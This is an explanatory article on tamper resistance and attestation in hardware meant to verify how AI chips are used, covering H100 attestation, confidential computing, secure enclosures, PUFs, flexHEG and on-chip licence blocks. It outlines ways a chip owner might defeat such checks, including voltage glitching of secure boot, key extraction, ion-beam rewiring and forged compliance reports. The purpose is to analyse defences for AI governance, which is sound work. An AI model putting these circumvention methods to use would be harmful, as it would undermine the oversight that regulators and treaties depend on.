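# Tamper resistance and trust in hardware that verifies AI chip use

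## What verification hardware must prove, and why its owner is the attacker

Proposals for hardware-based verification of AI chip use would use the chips themselves to help check whether the people who run them obey a rule. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The rule may come from a regulator, an exporting state that attaches conditions to a sale, or a treaty between rivals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the chip features involved "hardware-enabled mechanisms". The party that owns or operates the chips and claims to comply is the *prover*, and the party that checks the claim is the *verifier*.

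Interest in such hardware comes from a weakness in existing rules, which mostly rely on what the prover reports. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report large training runs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check. Export controls similarly assume that someone can tell where a chip goes and who uses it after the sale, but they provide no way to find out. A chip that gave signed evidence about itself could help with both problems if the verifier had good reason to believe that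 evidence.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is about where the chip is. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An exporter could use this to check that chips it sold to a data centre in Europe have not gone to another continent, which is the kind of check intended in chip-tracking legislation. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The timing actually locates whatever device holds the signing key, so the verifier has to assume that this device is the chip.

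Other claims concern the software a chip runs. An AI company might tell a regulator that a data centre runs only one approved model, behind a filter for dangerous requests, or that a model got a particular score on a particular safety test. The company would like to prove this without handing over the model or its customers' conversations.

A verifier may also want to know how much computation a chip has done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a small auditable processor beside each AI chip, inside a protective casing, to track the chip's work. Many such devices could together support the claim that a model's training took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre GPU that much of this literature uses as its example, already has counters for arithmetic operations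 and memory traffic. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest way to meter computation but also the weakest, because firmware interfaces expose them and NVIDIA built them for debugging.

Finally, hardware can check a licence. The chip holds a digital certificate that a regulator signs and periodically renews, and the chip slows down or stops when the certificate lapses. One design from RAND, a US policy research organisation, would cut a GPU to 1% of normal performance once the licence expired. If smugglers took such a chip abroad, the regulator would not renew its licence.

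A signed reply to a landmark, a count of operations and a licence check are only as trustworthy as the code that produces them and the key that signs them. The verifier therefore first needs to establish that the device is genuine and has loaded the expected software.

### How an attestation works

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. Attestations come from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operators. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works on its GPUs. In the 2026 study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the process on the H100 by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the chip and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

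In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the GPU's silicon. Each GPU has a different key, which nobody can rewrite and only one security processor on the chip can read. NVIDIA also issues a certificate showing that the key is genuine. The key is the GPU's *root of trust*, the small part of a device on which its other security claims depend.

When the GPU powers on, it goes through *secure boot*. A program in read-only memory runs first and checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). That firmware starts only if its signature is valid, and it then checks the piece after it. An owner cannot produce NVIDIA's signature for home-made firmware, so that firmware will not start.

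A valid signature shows who wrote the firmware but does not by itself show which version is running, and an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The chip therefore *measures* the software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit changes. The H100 then derives an *attestation key* from its fused secret and the firmware measurements, so the key depends on both the individual chip and the firmware. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

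The verifier now requests a report. It should include a fresh random number in the request, as *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) advises, because otherwise the owner could send an old report from a time when everything was in order. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also contains data that identify the driver and firmware versions, and the attestation key signs all of it.

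The verifier checks the chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root because a compromised driver might supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service that none of the certificates has been revoked, and it verifies the signature on the report. Then it downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

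NVIDIA is thus involved in nearly every step. It installs the key, signs the certificates, keeps the list of revoked certificates and publishes the reference values. Gloria Z finds this dependence on the vendor the hardest part of TEEs to accept, because anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could sign reports about software that no chip ever loaded.

### Why a GPU's report needs a CPU

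The H100's report covers the GPU's own firmware and configuration, but not the AI model, the training code or any program that checks compliance. Those start out on the host computer, whose central processor (CPU) sends work to the GPU. A GPU could therefore pass every check above while doing something the rule forbids.

For this reason, GPU confidential computing, NVIDIA's name for its TEE features, requires a *confidential virtual machine*. This is a whole virtual computer, with its own operating system, that runs inside a TEE on the CPU. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the hypervisor, the software the operator uses to create and manage virtual machines, out of it. The CPU also measures the virtual machine at launch and signs its own report.

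The GPU driver inside the virtual machine then agrees on secret keys with the GPU's firmware. Data sent to the GPU leave the protected memory encrypted, pass through a shared area that the operator can see, and cross the PCIe connection to the GPU, which decrypts them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together, and secrets such as the key to an encrypted model are released into the virtual machine only after that.

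The arrangement enlarges the *trusted computing base*, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. It now includes an Intel or AMD processor, its firmware, the operating system in the virtual machine and the NVIDIA driver. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's integrity too, because the virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who can falsify the CPU's half of the evidence doesn't need to tamper with the GPU. The GPU and its report can be genuine while the virtual machine runs something other than what its measurement indicates.

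Accurate measurements can also be incomplete. Gloria Z cites an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of WhatsApp's private AI service, which heavily emphasised settings that affect how the software behaves but that the launch measurement did not cover. A larger omission is that an attestation describes only one deployment. The same operator can start a second virtual machine, with a different model and no monitoring, that does not appear in the first one's attestation, so proof about every machine that reports does not cover the whole data centre. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If 1% of that capacity goes unreported, the hidden part performs 10^17 operations per second. In a little under four months it reaches 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

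### Confidential computing across many GPUs

Frontier models do not fit on one GPU, and GPU confidential computing now supports work spread over several. Policy papers have often named the lack of this support as the main technical obstacle. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it did not yet exist, and Ansari repeated the point a year later.

NVIDIA took the first step with its Hopper-generation chips, the H100 and H200, by introducing a mode called Protected PCIe. In this mode, one confidential virtual machine controls eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and the attestation also covers the switches. To gain speed, however, NVIDIA left out encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that someone who can tap those links may be able to read or alter data passing between the chips.

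The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for NVLink, but the software took longer to arrive. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper from August 2025, describes a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink. Release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) still listed Blackwell with only one GPU per virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight-GPU Blackwell systems were working with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. By 2026 NVIDIA listed the feature for its eight-GPU B200 and B300 systems. In NVIDIA's tests of a B300 system running a Qwen language model with 397 billion parameters, confidential mode reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load.

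NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to an entire rack. VentureBeat reported that the system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

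A frontier training run on 10,000 GPUs would occupy about 139 of these racks, and a verifier would have to combine their separate reports into one claim about one model. NVIDIA's speed tests also measured the use of a finished model, which loads the connections between chips differently than training does. These look like engineering problems that cloud customers will pay to have solved, but those customers have much less reason to pay for protection against the data center's owner.

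### From protecting a tenant to checking an owner

Confidential computing was developed around rented machines. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a cloud company's servers without letting the company's administrators read them. The hospital chooses the software, checks the attestation report and sends its data only if the report is right. The hospital's *threat model* is its statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Here the attacker is a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The cloud company itself has a reputation to lose, and its cameras and locked cages limit what any single employee can do to the hardware.

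NVIDIA's stated scope is consistent with this. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks, the replay of old data and "basic physical attacks", by which they mean the use of an *interposer*, a circuit placed on a connection such as PCIe or the memory bus to observe the traffic. For the host's memory, the GPU relies on whatever encryption the CPU maker provides. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give an example of such a physical attack, opening a chip's package to probe its internal wiring, and say this is difficult and will quite probably destroy the chip.

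In compliance verification the roles are reversed, and the owner of the machines is the party that gains if a false report is accepted. The owner also selects the software, controls the hypervisor, controls access to the building and passes the report to the verifier. Nobody inside the confidential virtual machine wants to keep the host out. The owner has the chip for its whole life and can work on it in a laboratory for months. The risk of destroying a chip would deter a cloud employee with brief access to someone else's server, but it matters little to the owner of 10,000 chips, who can sacrifice a few to learn how to open the next one.

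The verifier also has a weaker response to a wrong measurement than the tenant does. The tenant withholds its data, and the attacker gets nothing. A regulator usually has no data to withhold and needs a different sanction, such as refusing to renew a licence. Denial of service also matters here, although the vendors leave it out. An owner can disconnect a chip and blame a fault, so a workable rule has to specify how long a chip may go without reporting before the verifier treats it as a violation.

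Ansari quotes RAND researchers' finding that the protective features of GPUs now on sale, which NVIDIA designed for cloud customers who share machines, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". For example, encrypting the data that leave a chip does not stop its owner from disturbing the chip's power supply as it checks a licence. The researchers judged that these protections make circumvention gradually more expensive but do not prevent it, and they called for more work on keeping such mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands.

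Gloria Z, who is generally optimistic about TEEs, agrees about the threat. Under a treaty, the audited state has the chips and may have influence over the companies that make them, and it could extract keys comparatively easily with a device on the memory bus. Gloria Z still thinks the many individual weaknesses can be fixed, given years of adversarial testing and more open hardware designs. Whether they can depends a good deal on which owner the hardware has to withstand.

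### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers, arguing that writers on AI governance too often treat "tamper-proof" as a property a device either has or lacks.

Commercial actors, the lowest tier, want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mostly through logic. They might change the firmware where secure boot is weak, rearrange a training job so that monitoring software misclassifies it, or exploit a bug in the code that validates licences. Signed firmware and a properly enforced boot chain, which high-end chips already have in some form, can in principle counter much of this.

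The middle tier is well-funded groups outside government that operate where they face no legal consequences. They can buy equipment that records a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it performs cryptography, and use the pattern to work out the secret key. They can also "glitch" a chip by briefly disturbing its voltage at a chosen moment, so that it miscalculates and accepts an expired licence or fails to reduce a usage allowance. Ansari doubts that some published designs leave enough room for defences against these attacks. One design spreads thousands of licence-checking blocks across a chip, each with roughly 40,000 transistors, which seems to leave little space for glitch detectors and countermeasures against power and electromagnetic leaks.

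Nation states, the top tier, have laboratories that can strip a chip's packaging, probe its internal wires and use a focused ion beam to cut and rewire its circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger, because a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing reaches every chip in a production run.

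Ansari therefore sets a standard well short of perfection. Circumvention should cost the lower two tiers more than compliance would, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency works with nuclear material. This target is sensible, but it depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The tiers rank attackers by money and skill, but all of them have physical access to the chip, so a single cheap and well-documented physical attack would give the lowest tier a capability that had been limited to the middle tier and above. And the argument that attacks on individual chips do not scale applies to rewiring circuits but not to extracting a signing key, which an attacker needs to do only once before copying the key freely.

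### Forging compliance and stealing secrets

Attackers of any tier may pursue either of two aims, and a defence against one can be useless against the other. *Forging compliance* means getting the verifier to accept a false claim, such as that a chip is in Rotterdam, that a training run stayed under its limit, or that only the approved model was running. The forger is normally the owner. *Exfiltration* is the unauthorised removal of secrets, such as keys, customer data or a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). The attacker may be a criminal, a foreign intelligence service, an employee or, if the secrets belong to somebody else, the owner. Petrie and colleagues envisage AI developers placing protected models on chips in other countries, where the host would have a strong incentive to try to extract the weights. Provers, in turn, worry that a device with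 enough access to check their work can also leak the information it collects.

Some attacks forge compliance without revealing any secret, such as a voltage glitch that makes a chip accept an expired licence. Listening on a connection, by contrast, may reveal a great deal without changing anything the verifier sees. In experiments on the H100, Gu and colleagues found a weakness with elements of both. The GPU and its driver encrypt the content of the commands they exchange but leave most of the accompanying information readable, so the host can follow what kinds of operation are taking place. The host can also alter some of that information to make commands repeat, drop out or run in a different order, although it cannot rewrite the commands themselves.

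The two aims can also conflict. A verifier would want to read a chip's performance counters to learn how much computation it has done. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns these counters off in full confidential mode because they reveal enough about a program's behaviour to help an attacker infer secrets. The mode that best protects a model's weights therefore removes one of the most direct measures of the chip's work. To protect the weights and still measure the work, designers need a meter that reports totals to the verifier without revealing the details. The meter's signing key then becomes a target for both kinds of attacker, since whoever steals it can forge the meter's reports.

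## Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware

A meter that signs reports about an AI chip is useful only if the chip's owner cannot copy the signing key or bypass the meter. Most proposals therefore put the chip and the meter inside a *secure enclosure*, a casing that resists, records or reacts to intrusion. Writers on AI governance often call such casings "tamper-proof". *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a casing that would hold an AI chip and a small supervising processor. *Private Machines*, a product page from the security vendor HashiCorp, uses it for a server blade already on sale.

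In *Tamper Evidence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cryptography, Smith (2011) writes that marketing departments like the term "tamper-proof" but engineers regard it as an aspiration. Engineers speak more modestly of tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. Detection is of little use without a response, so the two are usually paired.

Hardware is *tamper-resistant* if its construction makes interference slow, expensive or likely to ruin the part the attacker wants. Smith defines hardware as *tamper-evident* if tampering causes an irreversible physical change that an auditor can later observe. Hardware is *tamper-responsive* if it detects interference as it happens and responds, for example by erasing its keys. One device can have all three properties.

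### An owner drills into the casing

An owner might drill into a sealed accelerator to copy the meter's key. If the casing is only tamper-resistant, the owner loses some hours and perhaps a few chips while learning where to drill. The verifier gains only that delay. It receives no warning, and once the drill is through, the owner can copy the key and use it to forge reports.

A tamper-evident casing may be just as easy to drill through, and the owner may extract the key the same afternoon, but the hole remains, and an inspector can find it three months later. The verifier learns of the attack late, and only if the inspector examines that device. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that an owner could report a small number of opened devices as "lost".

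If the owner drills into a tamper-responsive casing, the drill cuts or disturbs a sensing wire and a circuit erases the key within milliseconds. This keeps the key from the owner even if no inspector ever comes. But the verifier doesn't automatically learn of the attempt. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

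Erasing the key also leaves the AI chip working, so its owner can still train models on it but can no longer prove anything about it. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne distinguish claims about a chip's past compliance from guarantees of its future compliance. Tamper evidence can support claims about the past if inspectors have access to the chip. Guarantees about the future need a tamper response that disables the chip before the owner can get around the rules.

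Whether tamper evidence is enough also depends on the attacker. A *covert adversary* cheats only if the chance of being caught is low enough, so the prospect of leaving a permanent hole in the casing deters it. That prospect does not deter a state that has openly left a treaty. Tamper evidence also fails to protect a company whose model weights sit on a chip in someone else's building, because the weights will be gone by the time anyone finds the hole.

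### Seals and cameras

Tamper evidence is the easiest property to add to existing data centres. Petrie and Aarne propose borrowing from nuclear material monitoring, which relies on seals and round-the-clock video. Data centres typically have cameras already, but the owner runs them, so a verifier would want its own cameras or footage the owner cannot edit.

Smith gives seals as the basic example of tamper evidence but adds that they are often easy to defeat, and Petrie and Aarne cite work indicating that attackers could break some Cold War seals. Petrie and Aarne still argue for using seals because, although one skilled team may be able to open and reseal one device, doing this to a large fraction of a data centre without anyone noticing is much harder. This argument is reasonable if the owner wants thousands of unmonitored chips, but weaker if the owner wants only one signing key.

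Technicians regularly open servers for repairs, so Petrie and Aarne's development plan includes maintenance rules to prevent owners from passing off tampering as a repair. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce a usable system within one to three years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it commercially to protect model weights.

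### Meshes and batteries

A tamper-responsive enclosure needs a way to sense a breach. One common approach is to embed a long, winding conductor in the walls. A circuit inside repeatedly measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance and compares it with the expected value. A drill that cuts or displaces the conductor changes the measurement. Another approach is to send radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and detect changes in how they reflect. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only with metallic probes.

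An attacker may try to blind the sensors before drilling, so better enclosures also detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Several sensors can each trigger the tamper response independently, so an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling a single component.

All of these sensors need power, even when the accelerator is in a warehouse or on a lorry, so designers add a battery. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, the loss of battery power itself triggers the response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. However, this means that neglecting the battery destroys an expensive chip. A battery outside the casing is easier to replace but also easier for an attacker to reach.

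False alarms are costly for the same reason. A circuit sensitive enough to detect a thin probe may also be set off by heat and ageing. This is a harder problem for GPUs than for key-storage cards, because GPUs run hot and the heat can shift the sensors' calibration. In a data centre with 10,000 separately enclosed accelerators, a false alarm rate of 0.1% a year would destroy ten of them each year. Petrie and colleagues also require that nobody be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale. A rival state that found a way to do so could destroy a data centre's accelerators without entering the building.

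### Erasing keys and destroying chips

Erasing keys takes very little energy, and makers of key-storage devices have long experience with it. Disabling an AI chip is a newer problem, and Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to do it.

One method charges large capacitors during normal operation. If the enclosure detects a breach, it discharges them into sensitive parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy those parts. The method requires no change to the chip, so a third party could add it to existing accelerators.

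Another method uses *antifuses*. An ordinary fuse is a connection that a high current breaks, while an antifuse is a gap that a high voltage permanently closes. Designers could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip so that, for example, its multiplication circuits stop working once the nearby antifuses close. They would have to include these in the original design. Petrie and colleagues consider antifuses relatively simple to manufacture but leave open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair them quickly.

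A more experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when ignited by a small electrical pulse. Burning it would leave no doubt that the chip no longer worked, and would make the chip's design harder to study afterwards. However, including nanothermite would complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard if the mechanism were poorly designed.

### Enclosures that contain their own key

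A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) lets a device use a key without storing it. Small variations in manufacturing give every piece of hardware slightly different electrical properties. A circuit measures those properties and computes the key from them whenever the device needs it. PUFs normally measure a chip's own memory cells, but the same idea works with a conductive mesh in an enclosure's wall. If someone drills through the mesh, its properties change and the circuit can no longer compute the right key. Without the key, the owner cannot sign attestations or decrypt the data stored on the device.

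This works without a battery. An accelerator in storage contains no key to steal, and drilling into it destroys its ability to generate one. The device is vulnerable mainly when it is switched on.

Deriving a key from a PUF may take seconds, while active sensors react in closer to milliseconds. Once the device has started, it holds a working copy of its key, and drilling through the wall does not erase that copy. The device detects the damage only when it next measures the mesh, and by then an attacker may have read the key. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect that defending against some attacks would require both a PUF and active sensing.

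While the device uses the key, it also travels along wires and sits in registers, the small storage cells inside a processor, where an attacker with access to the silicon can try to read it. Some PUFs can produce many different keys, which reduces how often any one key is exposed. This does not help much with stored data, because decrypting a file always requires the key that encrypted it. A better defence is to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires without first destroying the PUF.

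PUFs are weaker still as a way to disable accelerators. The natural design uses the PUF's key to encrypt something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, which then stays encrypted if the owner breaks the enclosure. But the same firmware runs on every accelerator of that model, so an attacker who obtains one unencrypted copy can use it on all of them. Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak such a copy. Antifuses do not have this problem, because the attacker would have to repair each chip separately.

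### Attacks on the chip itself

An attacker who gets past the casing, or who faces a chip that has none, can use two broad kinds of attack.

*Fault injection* makes the chip miscalculate at a moment that helps the attacker. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot works this way. The attacker replaces the chip's firmware with an altered version, restarts the chip, and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right, the check wrongly succeeds and the altered firmware runs. A laser aimed at a specific group of transistors can have the same effect. Designers can defend against this by making the chip repeat an important check several times and compare the results, varying the timing of the check, or adding circuits that detect an abnormal voltage.

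*Probing* reads signals from inside the chip. After removing the packaging, an attacker can place microscopic needles on internal wires, or use a laser to detect voltages in the circuits without touching them. The attacker can also rewire the chip with a focused ion beam, for instance by permanently connecting the wire that carries the "licence valid" signal.

An attacker may have to repeat a glitch on every chip and after every restart, but one stolen signing key keeps working until someone revokes it. Stored keys therefore need stronger protection than most other parts of the chip.

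### FIPS 140 level 4

The closest thing to a public test of secure enclosures is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that store keys and perform cryptography. NIST, the US standards institute, runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and independent laboratories do the testing. The standard has four levels. According to Utimaco, a German maker of such devices, level 2 adds tamper evidence, level 3 adds a resistant housing or coating, and level 4 requires more advanced physical protection. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* associates level 4 with defences against environmental attacks, such as extreme temperatures or voltages. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes one certified product, Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, as an enclosure that immediately erases its secrets after a physical tamper event.

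In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with an overall level 4 rating, all from IBM and Private Machines. These were probably the ENFORCER R1 and three certified versions of IBM's 4769 and 4770 server cards. The count is now out of date because the certificates were issued under an older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. According to SecureW2, all FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical on 21 September 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for the IBM 4770, expires on the same date.

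It is unclear whether any product held an active overall level 4 certificate once the old ones lapsed. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under the new FIPS 140-3 in September 2025. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* promotes its CSe-Series to other manufacturers as a way to embed "FIPS 140-3 Level 4 validated cryptography" in their products. Yet when Utimaco (2026) announced a level 3 certificate for another product in May, it placed that product at "the highest current FIPS levels". The testing laboratory atsec lists the certificates it has worked on in *Cryptographic Testing*, where the only level 4 entries between 2023 and August 2026 are the two IBM cards.

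The lapse doesn't show whether the devices are still secure. IBM's earlier 4767 also had a level 4 certificate, and NIST's *Certificate #3164* lists "sunsetting" as the reason for its historical status. The count of four included only devices rated level 4 overall, and the overall rating also covers matters such as how users log in. According to NIST's *Certificate #3886*, Utimaco's CSe-Series reached level 4 for physical security under the old standard but only level 3 overall. The physical security rating is the relevant one when choosing an enclosure to resist drilling.

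Petrie and Aarne found no public break of the IBM and Private Machines devices, but they did find one of an older IBM card, the 4758. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from it using commands the card's software accepted, leaving the casing intact. The attack is therefore a warning about the software inside good enclosures more than about the enclosures.

The absence of public breaks is weak evidence of security. The makers publish little about their sensors, few researchers can afford to destroy many devices, and a government that had broken one would keep quiet. In August 2024, Petrie and his co-authors called it unclear whether nation-state attackers could compromise the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought such attackers probably could, and regarded the cost per device as the open question. A FIPS certificate shows that a device met a set of requirements but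 does not estimate the cost of defeating it.

AI hardware is far from meeting this standard. atsec lists the security coprocessors in AMD's Genoa and Turin server processors at level 1, and AMD's confidential virtual machines depend on these coprocessors. Manufacturers choose which level to apply for, so the rating may understate what these chips can withstand, but it does show what kind of attacker the manufacturer was asked to plan for.

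### Where to draw the boundary

An enclosure can surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or even a building. Components inside it can exchange data without encryption, but data that crosses the boundary needs encryption because the owner can attach equipment to the cables outside.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of that encryption for an H100. They assume about 75 operations per byte for AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and detects changes to it, and compare this with the chip's 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second. The chip exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, so encrypting that traffic would take

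3 × 10^12 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

of the chip's computing power, or dedicated circuits of comparable size. The same calculation gives about 3% for NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second, and 0.5% for the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. Purpose-built encryption circuits could be considerably more efficient, but the proportions show how the cost falls as the boundary moves outward. The table applies these figures to the layout of NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack.

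| Boundary | Traffic that needs encryption | Rough cost | GPUs exposed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU die, without its memory | Memory, NVLink, PCIe | 15% | 1 |
| Board section with one GPU and its memory | NVLink, PCIe | 4% | 1 |
| Server tray | NVLink, PCIe | 4% | 4 |
| Rack | PCIe to the network | 0.5% | 72 |

A larger enclosure is also quicker to design, since it can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack and doesn't have to fit around a particular chip. But it has more surface where an attacker could find a flaw, and breaching it gives the attacker more GPUs for the same effort.

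The need for repairs is another drawback of large enclosures, because for security nobody should open an enclosure after the manufacturer closes it. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. At that rate, a group of 72 GPUs would have a hardware interruption about once a month. Many such faults need only a restart, but over several years some GPUs in a sealed rack would fail permanently. The manufacturer could include spares, as makers of solid-state drives do. Including spares is easier in NVIDIA's rack, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of TPU chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

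Small enclosures have the harder cooling problem, because the wall sits between the chip and whatever removes its heat. For a flat wall, the temperature difference between the two sides is

ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the power, L the wall's thickness, k the thermal conductivity of the material and A the area. Petrie and colleagues worked this out for a 700-watt GPU with a die of 820 square millimetres behind 2 centimetres of copper. The difference is about 42 °C, so a chip cooled from outside at 20 °C would run at 62 °C. That is tolerable, but the calculation treats the copper's outer face as if it stayed at 20 °C, and an outer face at 45 °C would bring the chip to 87 °C. Newer chips also produce up to 1,200 watts, although over a larger area. A chip-level enclosure therefore has to be thin and highly conductive, which leaves less room for a mesh.

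The alternative is to enclose the cooling system with the chip. Air could pass through a metallised foam with no straight path for a tool, while radio sensors check the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled system, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought that enclosures could probably handle the heat but that specific designs still needed thermal calculations.

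These boundaries can be combined. A chip-level layer forces the attacker to use a tool such as a focused ion beam, and a casing around the whole tray makes it difficult to get that tool to the chip.

### One guarded processor

The flexHEG design, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", has the most detailed published plans. It would put a small auditable processor beside each AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne call this processor the *guarantee processor* and design it separately from the enclosure so that different parties can build the two. For example, rival states might want the processor's design to be public while each contributes to the enclosure.

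The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it can recompute random samples and catch false claims about what the chip has done. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and protection against glitches. To guard against hidden flaws in one manufacturer's processor, an enclosure could contain three processors from different manufacturers and use the result that at least two agree on.

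The processor's position determines how far a verifier can trust its measurements. A device that plugs into a spare slot depends on data from other components, and a skilled owner may be able to falsify that data. Petrie and Aarne prefer an *interlock*, which sits on the path that data must take into and out of the accelerator. They propose building it into the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because operators can already replace that controller with another manufacturer's. The interlock can then detect which accelerators exchange data, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and stop the traffic if the work breaks a rule.

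In their protocol, each guarantee processor creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and gives it to every approved recipient. This saves much computation in a large cluster, where one accelerator often sends the same data to many others. But an owner who breaks open one enclosure obtains the keys of every accelerator that sends it data, and can read or imitate their messages. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that they never share, which would expose the imitation but not protect data the owner had already read.

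An owner might also divert accelerators before anyone fits the guarantee processor. If the two are separate components, the accelerator could work normally on its own. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing them cryptographically, so that each accelerator runs only with its own guarantee processor.

### Thousands of small blocks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that distributes thousands of *security blocks* across the AI chip itself instead of using a central guard. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as routing data left or right. The block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations go wrong.

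To request a licence, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the authority signs a licence for that number alone, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The circuit that checks the signature needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus a little for the rest, this comes to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy

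10,000 × 40,000 / (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

of the chip.

The security comes from repetition, because calculations still fail elsewhere after an owner defeats one block. To use the chip, the owner has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie suggests making this harder by placing the security transistors right beside the essential ones. The most common ion-beam tools are also too coarse for the smallest features of modern AI chips. Petrie is mainly concerned about a secret project to unlock 10,000 or more chips with a budget of about $1 billion, and making thousands of precise edits on each chip would be a formidable obstacle even for a project of that size.

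Repetition helps much less against attacks that work the same way on every block. All copies of a block share any mistake in its logic, and a glitch that defeats one may defeat the others. Petrie proposes randomising when each block performs its checks, adding detectors that reset the allowance after a glitch, and mixing several block designs on one chip. Some of the alternative designs avoid public-key cryptography, in case quantum computers break it, but they have to store secrets on the chip. The main design stores only a public key, so an owner who reads the entire block learns nothing useful.

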